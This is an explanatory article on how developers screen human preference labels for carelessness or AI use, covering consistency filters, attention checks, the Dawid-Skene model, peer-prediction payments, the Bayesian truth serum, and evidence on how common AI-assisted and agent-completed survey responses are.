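Filtering may also remove some groups more than others. In PluriHarms, traits such as age, ethnicity and political views hardly predicted who was inconsistent, but the filter would still have removed more of the people with permissive views. In Park and colleagues' survey, the gap in repeat agreement between the most and least consistent groups was 5.2 percentage points for political groups, 3.9 for income groups and 3.5 for education groups.

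Small differences like these can greatly change how many people a cutoff excludes from each group. Suppose two groups have average repeat agreement of 82% and 77%, each with a standard deviation of 8 points across individuals. A rule that excludes everyone below 70% would remove about 7% of the first group and 19% of the second.

A consistency filter also favours people who use simple rules. In the kidney study, participants who weighed more details were less consistent, while someone who always chose the patient with more children would have been perfectly consistent. Similarly, someone who always picks the longer of two chatbot answers would pass the filter more easily than someone who reads both and finds it hard to choose.

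Removing inconsistent people can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Keswani and colleagues' individual models had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Removing the least stable group would raise average accuracy even if the predictions for everyone else stayed the same. Developers should report accuracy for inconsistent people separately, and look for other evidence of carelessness before discarding their labels.

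## How can careless or automated answers be told from sincere, unusual ones?

Suppose 20 people ask whether to move for a job. Nineteen prefer a response that lists pros and cons, and one prefers a response that suggests talking to family. That person may have clicked without reading, let a chatbot choose, or really wanted to talk to their family. The label is the same in all three cases, and nobody can check it the way a pharmacist could check an unusual answer about a drug dose. A developer also can't judge sincerity from how rare the answer is, so they have to look at how the person answered.

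Companies often have an expert relabel some of each annotator's work and count the matches. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this works poorly for preferences. In their model, an annotator considers a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise clicks at random. If a careful annotator picks the first answer with probability $p$ and the expert picks it with probability $p_e$, their labels match with probability

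$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, and the annotator and the expert each choose as a randomly picked person would. A careful annotator would match the expert 58% of the time, and one who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs would match 56.4% of the time. A standard test would need about 5,900 labels to tell these two annotators apart. If 95% of people preferred the same answer, the match rates would be 90.5% and 82.4%, and about 100 labels would be enough.

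Real preference data are often closer to the first case. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an inspector who knew exactly how many people prefer each answer would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of four datasets. The fourth needed far fewer, because most of its pairs had a clear favourite.

The method also penalises unusual tastes. If the expert leans 70–30 towards one answer and a careful annotator leans 70–30 towards the other, their labels will match only 42% of the time, less often than if the annotator flipped a coin.

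### Checks that don't depend on other people's tastes

Researchers can instead look for signs that someone read the answers and compared them.

| Check | Whom it catches | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in the task, such as "choose 'disagree' here" | People who don't read the questions | People who skim instructions but read the answers |
| A pair of identical answers | People who report a preference without comparing | People who assume there must be a difference |
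| The same pair with the sides reversed | People who always click on one side | People who default to one side when they have no preference |
| Response time | People who couldn't have read both answers | Fast readers, and people who spot a decisive flaw at once |
| A written reason | People who can't say anything about the answers | People who write little or are using a second language |
| A question with an obvious answer | People who click at random | People who misread it or have a reason nobody anticipated |

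A pair of identical answers makes a fair test because the right response, "about the same", doesn't depend on taste. Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale will choose the middle option 20% of the time, so fewer than 1% of random clickers would pass three such tests. The test doesn't work if participants have to choose A or B.

If researchers shuffle which side each answer appears on, they can often detect a habit of clicking on one side, and they don't need to repeat any pairs to do it. But a careful person who judges 15 pairs has a 3.5% chance of preferring the answer on the same side at least 12 times. In a study of 1,500 careful people, a cutoff of 12 would wrongly flag about 50.

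Few studies have measured how often sincere respondents are wrongly excluded. The closest evidence comes from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. Participants were recruited from Prolific and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Among the 199 participants who could copy and paste freely, the researchers suspected 46 of using AI, because they copied and pasted repeatedly or said they had used it.

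One question tested whether participants had understood a paragraph they had just read. About 15 of the 46 suspects got it wrong, as did about 14 of the other 153 participants. Excluding everyone who failed would have removed nearly as many unsuspected people as suspects, while keeping two-thirds of the suspects. Some of those 14 were probably careless, so excluding them wouldn't necessarily have been a mistake.

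Time limits have a similar weakness. Two 200-word answers take well over a minute to read, so someone who chooses within five seconds probably hasn't read both. But five seconds is enough to reject an answer in the wrong language. A long run of very fast choices is better evidence of carelessness than a single one. Speed also doesn't identify people who use AI. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

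A written reason can show that an unusual choice was sincere. For example, "I already talked to my family last week" explains why someone rejected an answer that most people would like. Fluency is a poor test of sincerity. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports Leib Litman's finding that respondents who looked like bots were often people abroad who knew little English and filled out surveys for money. A sincere participant writing in a second language could look much the same.

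Questions with obvious answers, also called golden questions, are harder to find for preferences than for facts. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a reward model to select them. But a reward model learns what most people like, so a question selected this way could wrongly flag a sincere person with different tastes as careless. It is safer to use questions where one of the answers being compared is plainly broken, such as one that stops mid-sentence or replies to a different question.

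No single check should be enough to exclude someone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants are careless, and a check catches 80% of them but also fails 5% of careful people. It flags 40 careless participants and about 48 careful ones. If the researchers exclude only people who fail two such checks, they remove 32 careless participants and two or three careful ones. The second calculation assumes that careful people fail the two checks independently, which won't hold if poor English makes both checks harder to pass.

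### The Dawid-Skene model

When several people label each item, a developer can also estimate everyone's accuracy from the labels alone. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, using doctors' conflicting assessments of patients. It assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody knows, and that each annotator has their own error rates. It estimates both in turn:

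1. For each item, take the majority's label as a first estimate of the truth.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these estimates to calculate their error rates. The full model keeps a separate rate for each true label, since a doctor may often miss a disease but rarely diagnose it in a healthy patient.
3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

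For tasks with a right answer, weighting raters by their estimated reliability is usually better than a plain majority vote, because two reliable doctors can outweigh three unreliable ones. With preferences, this weighting can underestimate the reliability of careful raters who hold a minority view.

Suppose five people compare answers to 20 questions, with the sides shuffled. On ten factual questions, one answer is wrong and everyone picks the other. On ten questions about tone, Ana, Ben and Carl always want the brief answer, while Dana and Eli always want the warm one. Step 1 takes the majority's choice as the truth, and step 2 then gives these results:

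| | Ana, Ben and Carl | Dana and Eli | Someone flipping a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 10 factual questions | 10 | 10 | 5 on average |
| Matches on the 10 tone questions | 10 | 0 | 5 on average |
| Estimated accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% on average |

Dana and Eli answered every question carefully and consistently, but they have the same estimated accuracy as someone flipping a coin.

Step 3 makes this worse. Suppose the software caps accuracy at 95%, so that nobody counts as infallible, and starts by treating both sides as equally likely. The odds that the brief answer is the true one are then

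$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^3 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.5}\right)^2 = 6{,}859 \text{ to } 1$$

The model now gives Dana's and Eli's votes no weight, and it turns a 3–2 split into a probability of 99.99% for the majority answer. The estimated labels haven't changed, so further rounds keep Dana and Eli at 50%. If the study had included only the tone questions, the model would have estimated their accuracy at 0% and counted their votes for the warm answer as evidence for the brief one. Cai and Li's method for product users has a similar weakness.

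Some variants assume that annotators belong to several hidden groups and that each question has a separate true answer for each group, rather than one for everyone. The model estimates who belongs to which group along with the answers and error rates. With two groups, all five people in the example would be perfectly accurate. The data support this reading, because two people flipping coins would agree on all 20 questions only about once in a million attempts. Researchers can choose the number of groups by hiding some labels and checking which version of the model predicts them best.

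However, such a model shows only that certain people answer alike. They might share a taste, misread the question in the same way, always pick the longer answer or all use the same chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users' written answers were more alike than other participants' answers, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35 (1 means the same). A group model could easily misclassify chatbot users as a minority with its own tastes.

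Both versions also need several people to label the same items, so they can't assess a user's choice between answers to their own question.

### Paying for honest answers without an answer key

Economists and computer scientists have tried to encourage careful, honest answers through peer prediction, which pays each participant according to how their answers relate to other people's.

The simplest version is to pay people when their answer matches another person's. If 70% of people prefer A, those who honestly choose A are paid 70% of the time and those who honestly choose B only 30%. Anyone who knows they are in the minority can therefore earn more by lying. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, point out that paying for agreement can suppress minority views in this way.

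More elaborate versions adjust the payment for what a person's answer implies about other people's answers. In an example from *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a journal's reviewers all start with the same expectations about submissions, and each gets an imperfect impression of a paper. A reviewer who likes the paper has reason to think others will like it too, so the payment can reward an honest report without anyone knowing how good the paper is. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) extended peer prediction to pairwise comparisons by scoring each comparison against two other people's judgments of related pairs.

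Chen and colleagues propose a simpler rule for people who rank several items. It compares a participant's ranking with other people's, adding a point for each pair of items in the same order and subtracting one for each pair in the opposite order. They prove that honesty is a participant's best strategy if others are honest and if, given everything the participant knows, each of their comparisons is more likely to match another person's than to contradict it. The second condition is plausible when people are judging a hidden quality, such as which of two student essays is better. It fails for someone who prefers religious answers and knows that most other participants don't.

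Researchers tested the rule on a dataset of people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with the people placed in random groups of 25. The real rankings generally earned more than random ones, and scrambling a ranking further lowered its payment on average. So the rule can detect random answers even when tastes differ. But the researchers calculated the payments after the rankings had been collected and assumed that the original rankings were honest, so the test doesn't show that the payments would make people more honest. A sincere person with unusual tastes would also have earned less than someone with common ones.

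A participant who gets a bonus only for scoring above a threshold may care more about their chance of reaching it than about their average score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) design scores that keep honesty the best strategy in such cases.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a score that doesn't automatically favour common answers. In the Bayesian truth serum, each participant answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who gives answer $k$ earns

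$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $y_j$ is the participant's own prediction of that share, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer $k$. The first term is the information score, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term, which has a positive weight $\alpha$, rewards accurate predictions.

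If 30% of people give an answer and the average prediction was that 20% would, the answer's information score is log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.4. An unpopular answer can therefore score higher than a popular one.

The score relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose those who prefer B expect 30% of people to share their view, while those who prefer A expect only 17% to prefer B. If everyone else answers honestly, participants can expect roughly these information scores:

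| | If they say A | If they say B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who prefers A | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Someone who prefers B | −0.12 | 0.40 |

People who prefer A and people who prefer B both do better by telling the truth. Those who prefer B expect their answer to be surprisingly common, because they think people who prefer A will underestimate how common it is.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that participants start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and that those who give the same answer draw the same conclusion from it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. The truth serum also requires a large group. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites an example with three respondents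 in which honesty is no longer the best strategy. It adds that a prediction of 0% can make the score fall without limit, so software has to restrict extreme predictions.

People also often know roughly how common a taste is. If everyone correctly expects 10% of people to want vegetarian recipes, that answer scores log 1, or zero, so vegetarians have no special reason to be honest. If people expect 15% instead, honest vegetarians score log(10/15), or −0.41, because others overestimate how common their taste is.

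Making the predictions also takes effort. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) used the truth serum in a survey about fairness and simplified the prediction question by merging a six-point scale into two categories. The truth serum also can't be used for a user's own question, because there is no share of other people's answers to predict.

### How often do people let AI answer for them?

A good payment rule doesn't help much if the participant isn't the one answering. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI system could complete surveys and pass standard quality checks, but he didn't show how often this happens in real studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that people debating the problem have confused three things: people who get AI help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and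 agents that maintain a survey panel account without human involvement. The distinction is useful, though the team has an interest in defending panels because one member works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

The best evidence on AI help comes from direct observation. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched 408 Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories with their records on the platform. The workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly and together had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions, and this share didn't rise over time.

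The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, but even they used ChatGPT on only about one in 18 of their submissions, going by the study's totals. These figures may understate AI use, because most of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see. They may also overstate it for Prolific as a whole, because the study included only regular ChatGPT users.

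AI use varies by task and platform. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy crowd work, and *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes clear signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to one lab. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by 84% of MTurk participants and 8% of Prolific participants in the same five-minute survey. The Prolific figure represents only four people out of 50. In two other Prolific groups of 50, they suspected one person in one group and nobody in the other.

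Estimates of how many survey respondents are AI agents conflict. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues recruited 5,200 participants from ten platforms. Their tests flagged 11% to 16% of MTurk respondents and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged answers looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences in quality between human participants on different platforms mattered several times more than AI use of either kind.

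*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its AI tests, depending on the platform. Of the people who took the tests in person, 2.4% also failed. If people fail at the same rate online and the tests catch every AI agent, about 4% to 40% of respondents would be agents.

The two studies used different tests and platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the first and supplied its detector, which in a trial correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 by people. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the detector. The low figures for agents on panels other than MTurk are therefore less certain than Sehgal and colleagues' 1% for AI help on Prolific.

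### How well do detectors and identity checks work?

Software that detects AI-written text works best when a model has written an answer from the question alone. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six detectors on real survey answers and AI-generated ones. They measured how often a detector rated a random AI answer as more suspicious than a random human one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The best detectors reached 79% to 93% on answers written from the question alone, but most scored between 50% and 65% when an AI system had completed a whole survey in the style of a particular person.

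Looking at patterns across all of a person's answers raised the average from 61% to 75%. But at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of human respondents, this method caught only 28% of AI respondents. If AI completed one in 100 surveys, nearly 95% of the respondents the method flagged would be human.

Panels also monitor behaviour such as pasting text and switching between browser tabs. According to Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, the company's optional checks catch about 79% of AI-assisted answers and wrongly flag 0.6% of genuine ones. Prolific also says a flag is correct 98.7% of the time, but that figure depends on how much of the text in its test was AI-written. If 100 of 10,000 answers involve AI, the checks would catch about 79 of them and wrongly flag about 59 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so more than four in ten flags would be wrong.

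Prolific's check for AI help covers only free-text answers. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of assisted submissions included AI help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer, which are the formats that most preference labels use. Researchers also rarely notice AI help. They approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost the same share as for unassisted ones. In 60 cases, the instructions clearly prohibited AI, and all of those workers still got paid.

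Asking people not to use AI may help. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, they suspected none of the 50 participants of using it, compared with four of 50 in the standard survey, though this difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk worked badly, with 29% of participants giving irrelevant or nearly empty answers. Asking participants whether they had used AI had mixed results, even though Xu and Malkin promised that the answer wouldn't affect payment. About 39% of MTurk participants admitted using it, but nobody on Prolific did, including the five Xu and Malkin suspected.

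Panels have concentrated on verifying who their members are. Prolific says it invites 13% of applicants from its waiting list, and 55% of those pass its entry checks. Applicants must show a government document and record a live video selfie, which the company compares with the document. Prolific also asks members for new selfies without warning and gives them one hour to respond. It suspends those who fail and makes those who miss the deadline repeat the entry checks.

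These measures make it harder to run fake accounts or several accounts at once, but a verified person can still have a chatbot choose the answers. The measures may also discourage some of the people whose preferences are hardest to collect, such as those without identity documents or those who want to ask about an illness or a debt without giving a company their passport.

### Why automated answers damage first-party labels

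A first-party label is valuable because it comes from the person it describes. If a participant lets a chatbot choose, the dataset contains a third-party label under the participant's name. In a factual task, the chatbot's answer might be just as good or better, and an expert could check it. But a preference label is wrong if the participant would have chosen differently, even if the choice is sensible, and only the participant knows. Some participants do use AI this way. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, about 55% of the assisted submissions included AI help with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation.

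Chatbots' choices can also bias a result more than careless clicking does. Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A over B. If 10% of participants click at random, the measured share will be 41%. If the same 10% use a chatbot that always picks A, it will be 46%. Collecting more labels in the same way won't reduce this error. AGI's *L'allarme* (2026) reports a warning in *Nature* that contamination of 3% to 7% can invalidate a study's conclusions when the effects are small. If only 1% of participants used the chatbot, the measured share would be 40.6%. That error hardly matters for choosing between two models, but it could matter for detecting a very small difference.

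Xu and Malkin found some evidence of such bias. Suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice questions about drones significantly differently from other participants. For example, they said they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. The researchers couldn't tell whether these answers came from AI or from participants clicking carelessly.

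Some quality checks would make automated labels look better than real ones. A chatbot that consistently picks the same kind of answer will have high repeat agreement, so filtering out inconsistent people would increase its share of the data. Automated labels can also make an automatic judge seem more accurate. If a judge matches people's own choices 60% of the time and a similar chatbot's choices 90% of the time, replacing 10% of the labels with the chatbot's will raise the judge's measured accuracy to 63%. A developer could wrongly conclude that the judge had become better at predicting what users want.
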